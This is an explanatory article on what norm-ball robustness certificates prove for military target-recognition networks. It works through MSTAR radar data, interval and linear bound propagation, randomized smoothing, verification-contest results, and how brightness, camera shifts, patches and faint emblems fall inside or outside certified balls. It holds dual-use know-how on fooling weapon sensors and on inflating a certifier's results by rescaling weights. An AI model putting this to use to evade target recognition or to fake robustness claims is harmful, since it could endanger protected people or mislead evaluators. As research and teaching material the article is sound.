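# What norm-ball robustness certificates mean against camouflage, weather and physical adversarial patches

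## What a target-recognition network does and what a robustness certificate states

A target-recognition network is a neural network that finds or identifies military objects in images from a camera, radar or other sensor. Engineers train it on labeled examples so that it can classify new images by object type, such as tank, truck or bulldozer. Small changes to an image, some of them invisible to a person, can cause the network to make mistakes. In response, computer scientists have developed methods to prove that no change of a stated kind to a given image can alter the network's output. They call such a proof a robustness certificate. Most certificates cover small changes in pixel values. In the field, mud, netting, fog, turned turrets and painted patterns also change how a target appears to a weapon's sensor, so a certificate's value to a military user depends on whether it covers changes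 like these.

### Images, scores and margins

The input to a network is an array of numbers. Much of the research on recognizing military vehicles uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna used it in a typical form in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024), with 128 by 128 pixels per image and ten classes of vehicle. Each image is a list of 16,384 numbers, each recording how strongly a small patch of ground reflected the radar. A color photograph of the same size has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

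A classifier turns the array into one score per class and gives the image the label with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If an image of a T-72 tank scores 6.1 for "T-72", 4.0 for "T-62" and less for everything else, the margin is 2.1, and a change to the image alters the label only if it closes that gap. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) works through a network small enough to check by hand, with two input numbers and two scores. For the input (0, 0) the scores are 1 and −0.5, a margin of 1.5, and the first score stays ahead for every pair of inputs between −1 and 1. Because this square of inputs contains infinitely many points, a proof has to cover all of them at once.

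Detection is harder because an image may contain several objects or none. A detector gives each object it finds a box, a label and a score. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on hardening detectors against attack, notes that certificates are difficult to extend to detectors because the output is no longer a single label, and a box can shift while its label stays the same. *VerifIoU* (2024) treats the box's position as a separate property and computes limits on how far its overlap with a reference box can fall. Its test case was a single runway in each image, and it leaves the step that discards duplicate boxes for later work. According to *LipSSD*, this kind of formal verification does not yet apply to large detectors.

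Fielded systems may also run several programs in sequence. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a radar setup in which a pre-screener searches a scene of a square kilometer or more and cuts out small "chips" that may contain a target. Another program then evaluates each chip. A certificate for that program doesn't cover a tank that the pre-screener missed.

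### What the proof covers

Take a classifier f, an image x and a set S(x) of changed versions of x. A robustness certificate is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The perturbation set S(x) may contain all images whose pixel values lie within a fixed distance of x (a norm ball), all rotations of x by up to ten degrees, or all copies of x with a sticker of bounded size anywhere on the image.

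Proving robustness requires fixing the network, the input image and the bound on changes to the image in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines each task in the yearly contest as one network, one property and a time limit. For example, the network might classify handwritten digits, and the property might be that its label for one image stays the same under any change within a given bound. The competing program can prove the property, return a counterexample (an image within the bound that receives another label) or give up. A proof covers only the weights and image it was made for, so a retrained network or a new image needs a new proof.

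The list of images that the developers certified includes none from the field. An operator could in principle run the proof program on each new image, but the guarantee would then cover further changes to the captured image x, which already shows the effects of any fog in front of the vehicle and any paint on it.

### Stability, correctness and coverage

The formula states only that the network is stable, meaning that its output is the same across the whole set, although the phrase "certified robust" can suggest more. A draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability in this sense, as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input".

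A stability proof does not establish that the network's output is correct. A network that labeled every image "truck" would pass a stability proof for any perturbation set. A network can also give the right label for the wrong reason. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image, which removes the vehicle and leaves a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle in 73.3% of test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 99.1% with whole images. This is a preprint by one author, but the MSTAR part reproduces an effect that other researchers have reported since 2004. It shows that a network can often identify the vehicle from the ground alone, but not how much an ordinary network relies on the ground. A valid stability proof for such a network might therefore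 be, in large part, a proof about its response to the ground rather than to the vehicle.

Coverage means that S(x) contains the inputs the sensor will encounter. Proof methods take S(x) as given and do not add conditions such as fog to it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on formal methods, lists "domain" under a separate heading from stability. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) quotes the draft standard's definition of a domain as the set of possible inputs, characterized by attributes of the environment.

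Shaya's tests on a newer radar collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, which *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced, show how badly a network can do outside its familiar domain. The network was right on 96.8% of held-out images from the scenes used in training, but on only 22.8% of images from new scenes. Accuracy on new scenes rose to 30.8% when training and test images showed only the vehicle, so the unfamiliar background accounted for part of the loss. A norm ball around an image of a truck in a training scene would not normally contain an image of the same truck parked in front of a factory.

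### Accuracy figures, and why a test is not a proof

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which the proof also succeeds. *MRCert* (2026), on defenses against patches, combines the two conditions in one formula, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applies the same conditions at a stated radius. If a network labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and the verifier can prove stability for 600 of those, clean accuracy is 95% and certified accuracy is 60%. The other 350 correctly labeled images may or may not be fragile, since the verifier may have found a counterexample or run out of time. The 60% means little without the perturbation set, because a small enough set would raise certified accuracy to clean accuracy.

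Certified accuracy is trustworthy only if the method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a case that is not robust. A sound method may still fail to certify a robust case. Meng and colleagues call a method complete if it avoids such false alarms, and they observe that recent methods commonly give up completeness to stay sound and handle larger networks. Ladner and colleagues also prioritize soundness in their scoring rules, which award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, give none for an undecided case, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer.

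Many robustness proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the chip that runs it rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues tightened their checks on counterexamples in 2026 for this reason, though they concede that results can still depend on the details of execution in cases extremely close to the boundary between two answers. A proof made on a workstation may therefore not hold exactly on the processor in an armed aircraft.

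A test, unlike a certificate, covers only the images tried. Fein-Ashley and colleagues added slight random noise to every pixel of the MSTAR images and found that the accuracy of a standard network fell from 97.26% to 95.33%. This result is useful, but each run tries only one noisy version of each image. If every pixel of a 128 by 128 image can take any of seven neighboring gray levels, there are 7 to the power of 16,384 possible images, a number with almost 14,000 digits, and an attacker would not choose among them at random.

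Researchers therefore also run programs that search for damaging changes and report the share of images on which the search failed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports this figure next to certified accuracy and notes that it can never be lower than certified accuracy. The true share of robust images lies between the two. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) states that attacks can overestimate robustness and certificates can underestimate it.

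### Operating conditions

Long before anyone certified a target-recognition network, engineers described a system's coverage in terms of operating conditions, the states of target, surroundings and sensor under which they train, test or use it. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) set out the conditions that the MSTAR program aimed to handle. These were meant to reflect real battlefields and included the angle of view, moving parts, differences in equipment, cover by other objects, and variation among vehicles of one class.

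Under MSTAR's standard operating conditions, the training and test images are similar. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) states that the radar looks down at 17 degrees below the horizontal for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images. Under extended operating conditions, the test images differ more from the training images because they are taken at 30 or 45 degrees or show another version of the vehicle. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) reports that researchers have since added so many setups of their own that their results are hard to compare directly. The accuracies near 99% that papers report for MSTAR are for the standard conditions.

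A change in angle alone can lower accuracy. In Shaya's experiments on the newer civilian collection, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

The table divides the field changes that matter for certificates in the same way and shows them next to what Wise and colleagues list for the public MSTAR images.

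| | In the public MSTAR images | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fuel barrels, reactive armor, vehicle versions, turned turrets, open hatches | Pose, paint, adversarial patterns |
| Surroundings | Differences between collections | Partial cover, light, weather |
| Sensor | Downward angles from 15 to 45 degrees, synthetic noise | Height and angle of view, noise |

The row for surroundings has little in it, and the middle column doesn't include paint. Light and weather mainly affect cameras, because this kind of radar works day and night in any weather. Paint also mainly affects cameras, as with the striped trucks in Ukraine. Decoys don't fit any of the rows, because a decoy is a different object made to look like a target. Its correct label is therefore different, and a network that consistently labels it a tank has failed.

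An image is out of distribution if it is unlike the network's training images. Any change in the right-hand column can produce such an image, and a certificate does not detect it. Some class always has the highest score, so a stability proof can succeed around an image of a vehicle type that was never in the training data. Shaya tested a similar case in which most vehicle types had training images at the test angle but a few did not. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. The network assigned most images of those few types to the types that had training images at that angle.

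### Missing a target and attacking the wrong object

In a weapon, the network's two most important errors are missing a real target and mistaking a protected object, such as an ambulance or a civilian bus, for a target. A miss leaves an enemy vehicle in action, while a false alarm may kill people whom the law of war protects and raises its own legal duties. Tests of radar systems measure the two errors separately. Wise and colleagues score a system by plotting its probability of detection against its probability of false alarm.

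The usual certificate doesn't distinguish between these errors. In the contest that Ladner and colleagues run, a robustness property fails if any other class can score highest. Relabeling a T-72 as a bulldozer counts as a violation, as does relabeling a bulldozer as a T-72, or a T-72 as a T-62, though the last might make no difference to a decision to fire. The contest's format also allows one-sided properties, such as requiring that no image in the set around a picture of an ambulance receives any target label, but a developer would have to ask for that proof specifically. An ordinary stability proof can succeed around a picture of an ambulance that the network already labels an armored personnel carrier, and it then guarantees that the mistake persists under every change in S(x).

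## How norm-ball certificates are computed

Most robustness certificates cover a norm ball. A developer defines the ball by choosing a way to measure distance and a radius, the maximum distance allowed, usually written ε. The two main proof methods are bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's scores, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

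### Distances between images

Let x be the original image and x′ a changed version, with pixel values running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Researchers mainly use three distances:

- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.
- The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²), to which every changed pixel contributes.
- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, however large the differences.

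An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets every pixel move by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, all at once and in any combination. An L2 ball works more like a shared budget. In a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels, an L2 radius of 1.16 allows one pixel to go from black to white, or all 16,384 pixels to move by about 2.3 steps each. An L0 ball of radius 2 lets any two pixels take any values. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count as it was.)

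The shape of the ball affects how hard the proof is. An L∞ ball is a box with a separate range for each pixel, which suits programs that compute with ranges. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the vast majority of work on proving robustness uses L∞ balls. An L0 ball of radius 2 in the same radar image consists of about 134 million boxes, one for each pair of pixels.

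### Bound propagation with intervals

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the method:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

margin = 2·h1 + h2 − 0.4

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The label stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2, h2 is 0.5 and the margin is 0.5.

If each input can move by up to 0.05, which is an L∞ ball of radius 0.05, the first input lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and the second between 0.35 and 0.45. The smallest possible value of x1 − x2 is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so h1 is at least 0.1. The smallest possible value of x1 + x2 − 0.5 is 0.55 + 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.4, so h2 is at least 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 2 × 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Since this is above zero, the method certifies the image. A real network has many more layers, but the program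 treats each in the same way, turning limits on the layer's inputs into limits on its outputs.

At a radius of 0.1, the same steps fail to prove that the network is robust, although it is. The first input can fall to 0.5 and the second can range from 0.3 to 0.5, so h1 is at least 0 and h2 is at least 0.3. This gives a lower bound on the margin of 0 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, while the true minimum is 0.1. The bound is too low because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent. Minimizing h1 requires x2 = 0.5 and minimizing h2 requires x2 = 0.3, so no single image can do both.

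### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Linear methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. At a radius of 0.1, x1 − x2 never falls below zero, so both ReLUs simply pass their inputs on. Substituting gives

margin = 2(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.4 = 3·x1 − x2 − 0.9.

The program puts in the extreme values only at this point. With x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5, the minimum is 0.1, which is exact.

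The method becomes inexact once a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. At a radius of 0.14, x1 − x2 ranges from −0.08 to 0.48, so the graph of h1 bends within that range. A linear method replaces the bent graph with straight lines guaranteed to lie below and above it. Here DeepPoly would use x1 − x2 as the lower line, which gives a lower bound of 3 × 0.46 − 0.54 − 0.9 = −0.06. The true minimum is 0.02, so a robust image again goes uncertified.

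Branch-and-bound removes the bend by splitting the problem into cases. If x1 is at least x2, the margin is 3·x1 − x2 − 0.9, which is at least 2·x1 − 0.9 because x2 is no larger than x1. If x1 is at most x2, h1 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.9, which is also at least 2·x1 − 0.9. Since x1 is at least 0.46, the margin is at least 0.02 in both cases, so the proof succeeds.

| Radius | Lower limit from intervals | Lower limit from linear bounds | True minimum |
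|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.14 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.16 | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.02 |

The network is fragile at a radius of 0.16, where the input (0.44, 0.44) gives a margin of −0.02. A complete program would return this input as a counterexample.

More precise methods take longer. Intervals take little more computation than running the network twice. For linear bounds, the program must trace an expression for each unit back through all the earlier layers. Splitting can double the work for every ReLU whose input range includes its bend, so 30 of them could produce over a billion cases. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. They verify similar images together, which was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying them one by one, but they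 used small networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

The leading program, alpha-beta-CROWN, is designed to settle as many cases as it can without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to get the best limit and, when it splits, uses the condition for each case (such as x1 ≥ x2) in calculating the bounds. In the example above, a line with slope 0.5 would have given 0.02 without splitting. Marabou, which grew out of work on logical constraint solvers, also splits cases.

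The 2026 verification contest gives a rough idea of how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, used adjusted linear bounds without splitting and proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN. Part of the gap has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organizers of several image benchmarks had removed the cases that plain linear bounds could prove.

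### A limit on how fast the margin can change

Another kind of proof needs less computation. It uses a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that moving the input by an L2 distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If the margin is larger than L·ε, every image within ε of the input gets the same label. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, compute L by multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. The two factors in the small network are √2 and √5, so L is about 3.16. Dividing the margin of 0.5 by 3.16 gives a certified L2 radius of 0.158.

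That is exact in this example because the input (0.45, 0.45) lies at this distance and has a margin of zero. In a deep network, the product usually overstates the true rate of change because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Developers therefore have to train the network to keep L small. The advantage is that the program computes L once and can then certify an image using only the network's scores.

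### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design, unlike bound propagation, which has to follow every layer. Most later work builds on the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). Their method adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, runs the network on the noisy image, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. This whole procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it.

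Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and q the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer is the same for every image within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If all the remaining votes go to one rival, q is 1 − p and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

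The certificate relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. Moving the image by a distance r moves its cloud by the same distance, and the certificate must bound how many copies then lose the winning label. The calculation uses only the fact that the network gives 1% of the original cloud another label. In the worst case, all of this 1% lies on the side toward which the cloud moves, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that no other arrangement makes more copies lose the winning label.

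The problem is then one-dimensional. The boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the center of the cloud, and moving the image by r brings the center r/σ standard deviations closer to it. The winning label still has at least 91% of the votes after a move of 0.5, and at least 63% after a move of 1.0. At r = 1.16 the center reaches the boundary, the guaranteed share falls to one half, and a rival label could win.

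Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. At the commonly used 99.9% confidence level, the program has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstating p for a given image. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the winning label, the lower limit is about 0.976 rather than 0.99, and with σ = 0.5 the radius shrinks from 1.16 to about 1.0. Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. At the same σ, it is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. A developer who certifies 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence should allow for up to ten false certificates. The confidence level covers only errors from random sampling of the noise, not the likelihood of an attack.

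The guarantee doesn't cover a system that runs the original network once per frame. The system must also take the vote when deployed, which requires hundreds or thousands of runs per frame, and the underlying network must recognize objects through heavy noise. Raising the noise level σ increases the radius for a given share of votes, but it also hides more of the image and makes the vote less decisive.

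An L2 radius also shrinks when converted into an L∞ radius. In the 128 by 128 radar image, an L2 radius of 1.16 converts to an L∞ radius of only 2.3 steps per pixel. In a 224 by 224 color photograph, which has 150,528 values, the same L2 radius converts to less than one step per value.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The yearly VNN-COMP contest is the main public comparison of programs that use bound propagation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams. In 2026 there were eleven, with 13 programs. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. This rate measures how often the program reaches an answer, not how robust networks are. Contributors also choose the tasks and set the radii, and many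 tasks do not involve images.

Six networks that one contributor trained specifically for certification are more useful for that purpose. The contributor described them as state of the art and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. All the figures in the table are for the L∞ norm and come from Ladner and colleagues.

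| Images and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

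Training for certification at the larger radius greatly lowers ordinary accuracy. Networks trained without regard to robustness label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 57% here. Accuracy falls because training optimizes for tight bounds as well as correct labels, which rules out many of the most accurate solutions.

Certified accuracy also depends on how long the program is allowed to run. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but more than twice as many undecided images. If all the undecided images were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. Across the six networks, the program spent about 35 days of computing time on 2,994 images that it left undecided.

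Progress at the larger radii may have stopped for now. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares training methods that rely on interval bounds, after tuning them all the same way. The oldest methods did much better than earlier papers had reported, and some were still among the best at larger radii. Some of the apparent progress may therefore have come from more careful tuning of newer methods. The paper recommends training networks that are quick to verify rather than spending more time on the last few images.

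For larger images, the best-known figures come from smoothing and use the L2 norm. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) reached 71% at the same radius by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before an ordinary network labeled each copy. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table because the norm, radius and images all differ.

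None of these certified accuracies is for aerial, thermal or radar images. CIFAR-10 includes trucks and aircraft, but they appear as large, centered objects in everyday photographs. A developer of a target-recognition network would have to train and certify it on target data and choose a radius suited to the sensor, since a step of 1/255 has no fixed physical meaning in a radar image.

### Large networks and detectors

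The largest network in the 2026 contest, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and works on ImageNet photographs. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it, but this does not show that the problem of size is solved. The properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values, and a random procedure chose in advance which pixels could change. A proof for one chosen pixel is much weaker than an L0 certificate of radius 1, which would cover every choice of pixel. The benchmark description gives no radius for the changes.

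More modern designs remain difficult to certify. For two small vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 1/255. These networks had two and three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%. Alpha-beta-CROWN also proved the property in 66 of 72 cases for the contest's version of the detector YOLO, which takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller core than the original. This property requires only that at least one box still shows the same object with enough confidence, so it does not rule out extra false boxes elsewhere in the image.

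Networks not trained for robustness usually fail outright. The contest included three small networks that recognize traffic signs, tested at L∞ radii from 1 to 15. No program proved robustness in any of the 45 tasks, and alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them.

When exact proof takes too long, some programs offer a weaker result. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that normally computes the full set of outputs a network can produce for a set of inputs. For large networks, the tool can instead sample inputs at random from the set and estimate a range that will contain the output for another random input with a stated probability. This is weaker than a smoothing certificate, whose radius covers the worst image in the ball, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

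The same tool can also account for small errors in the network's weights, such as those from storing them with fewer digits to fit a small processor. In a test on 100 images of handwritten digits, it proved that 69 would keep the same label under weight errors of 0.2% in one layer, roughly the effect of rounding to 8 bits. An earlier method proved this for 13 images. The tool does not yet model the rounding that the processor does during the calculation.

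### Errors in the proof programs

A sound method can still give false certificates if the program implementing it has a bug. Tobler and colleagues found two such bugs in an earlier program that used Lipschitz bounds. In one test, they took a digit classifier with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behavior essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly labeled and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Someone selling a network could use this trick to make it look robust. Tobler and colleagues' own certifier comes with a machine-checked proof that its code does what the mathematics requires.

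The contest also reveals errors. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, 58 for nnenum and one for alpha-beta-CROWN. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which placed second and third, had none, although Vibecheck's developers had an AI system write its code over two months.

A clean record is only weak evidence that a program's proofs are valid, because the contest penalizes a false proof only when someone produces a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 properties, compared with the winner's 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound programs. ACT received full points, but its score doesn't show whether the additional proofs are valid.

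### Certifying a new image in use

Stability requires no label, so a program can check it even for an image that has just arrived from the sensor, whereas certified accuracy requires correct labels and a developer can calculate it only for a test set. Tobler and colleagues designed their certifier to check incoming images. It computes L in advance, so for each image it only has to compare the gaps between the scores with L·ε. Branch-and-bound may need minutes for the same check, and smoothing needs a new vote.

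Certifying a large library of images in advance would not replace this check. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the L∞ distances between the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look much alike. The closest two were 0.33 apart, well beyond the usual radius, so the ball around an image did not contain even its nearest neighbor. A new photograph of a tank would similarly fall outside the balls around the photographs on file.

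If an attacker has altered the image by no more than ε, the unaltered image lies within ε of the one the network received. A successful check at radius ε therefore proves that the network would have given the unaltered image the same label. A failed check is harder to interpret. The image may be near a real boundary between two classes, where no useful classifier can be stable, or the bounds may be too loose for a proof.

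No version of the check can establish that the label is right. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains why by comparing image recognition with a factorial program that Alan Turing proved correct in 1949. Turing could compare the program with the mathematical definition of a factorial, but there is no such definition of an image that shows a cat or a T-72. An operator can use the check to learn what share of incoming images have stable labels, but needs another source of information, such as a second sensor or a human observer, to learn how many of those labels are correct.

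## How far field changes move an image, and whether norm-ball robustness carries over

A norm-ball certificate covers a change in the field only if that change is small in the chosen norm. For simple changes, such as brighter light or a slight camera movement, the distance is easy to work out by hand. The illustrative calculations below assume a 224 by 224 color photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1. They compare each change with two radii, the common L∞ radius of 8/255 and the L2 radius of 1.16 from the earlier smoothing example.

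### Brightness, movement and patches

If the sun comes out and every pixel brightens by 0.1, a person sees the same scene in slightly better light. Each value changes by 25.5 of the 255 steps, more than three times the L∞ radius. The L2 distance across all 150,528 values is 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8, which is 33 times the L2 radius.

Suppose a dark vehicle with pixel values of 0.2 stands against a bright sky with values of 0.8, and the camera moves just enough to shift the picture sideways by one pixel. Along the vehicle's edge, a column of pixels switches between dark and bright, a change of 0.6 or 153 steps. If the edge is 100 pixels tall, the L2 distance is √(100 × 3 × 0.6²) = 10.4. Shifting an edge only two pixels tall would take the image out of the L2 ball, and shifting any edge with a contrast above 8/255 takes it out of the L∞ ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial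 Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about images in general, that a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large in any of these norms.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give distances for two real photographs. In earlier work, a slight shift or rotation of these photographs had led a network to label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Each photograph was only 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 values. In both, at least 3,010 values changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the largest change to a single value was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

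A patch changes few pixels, but it can change them completely. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers about 2% of the larger photograph. If it turns black pixels white, the L∞ distance is 1, the maximum, and the L2 distance is about 55. Proofs of robustness to patches therefore limit where the pixels may change instead of how much.

A larger radius would not solve the problem. Smoothing would need a σ of about 10 to cover the brightening, even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label. That is ten times the range from black to white, so little of the vehicle would be visible in the noisy copies. A ball of that size would also contain images that need a different label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, about half the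 distance of the brightening.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, raise a related objection for changes in camera position. A large enough ball might contain the view from the new position, but it would also contain so many other images that the bounds would be too loose to prove anything.

### Small changes that matter

Norm balls have the opposite fault when a small change should change the label. Suppose an army truck and a military ambulance are the same model, and only the ambulance has an emblem on its side. In the photograph, the emblem is 10 by 10 pixels and differs from the paint around it by 0.05 in each of the three colour channels, so its L2 size is √(300 × 0.05²) = 0.87. If a developer certifies the photograph without the emblem as "truck" at a radius of 1.16, the photograph with the emblem lies inside the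 ball. The network must then label the ambulance "truck" too, which is wrong even though the proof is valid.

An emblem with a contrast of 0.05 is faint, though a person could probably make it out on a plain surface. Real emblems have much stronger colors, but haze and distance weaken them. Haze that lets through a quarter of the contrast would reduce an emblem's contrast from 0.2 to 0.05. At a contrast of 0.5, two pixels of the emblem would be enough to move the image outside the ball.

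No developer can certify both photographs correctly at this radius. They are 0.87 apart, so if the network labels them differently, the two certified radii cannot add up to more than 0.87, or about 0.43 each if they are equal. The conflict remains in L∞, where the photographs are 12.75 steps apart and two balls with a radius of 8 steps would overlap.

Whole vehicles can be just as small when they are distant. A truck that covers six by three pixels in an aerial photograph, with a contrast of 0.15 against the road, has an L2 size of 1.10. If a classifier answers "truck" or "no truck", a certificate of radius 1.16 around a photograph of the empty road guarantees that the classifier will miss this truck.

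| Change to the photograph | L∞ distance (steps of 1/255) | L2 distance | Should the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten every pixel by 0.1 | 25.5 | 38.8 | No |
| Shift an edge 100 pixels tall by one pixel | 153 | 10.4 | No |
| Cover 2% of the pixels with a patch | Up to 255 | Up to 55 | No, if the vehicle is still recognizable |
| Add the faint emblem | 12.75 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Add the distant truck | 38 | 1.10 | Yes |

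By L2 distance, the two changes that should alter the label are the smallest in the table. An L2 radius would have to be at least 38.8 to include the brightening and at most about 0.43 to exclude the emblem. The corresponding L∞ limits, 25.5 steps and about 6.4 steps, are closer together, but L∞ does badly on the shifted edge. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a similar reason for preferring L∞ to L2. In his examples with handwritten digits, the L0 and L2 norms both put some pairs of different digits closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of it.

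### Excessive invariance

Experiments with people confirm that a small distance doesn't guarantee that two images look alike. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool only a network, and some saw images altered to mislead people as well. All the alterations stayed within distances that earlier work had treated as negligible. When the researchers changed about 4% of the pixels in a digit, people labeled it correctly only 3% of the time. Because the researchers designed these changes to mislead people, the result shows that the norm permits such changes, but not that published attacks usually fool people.

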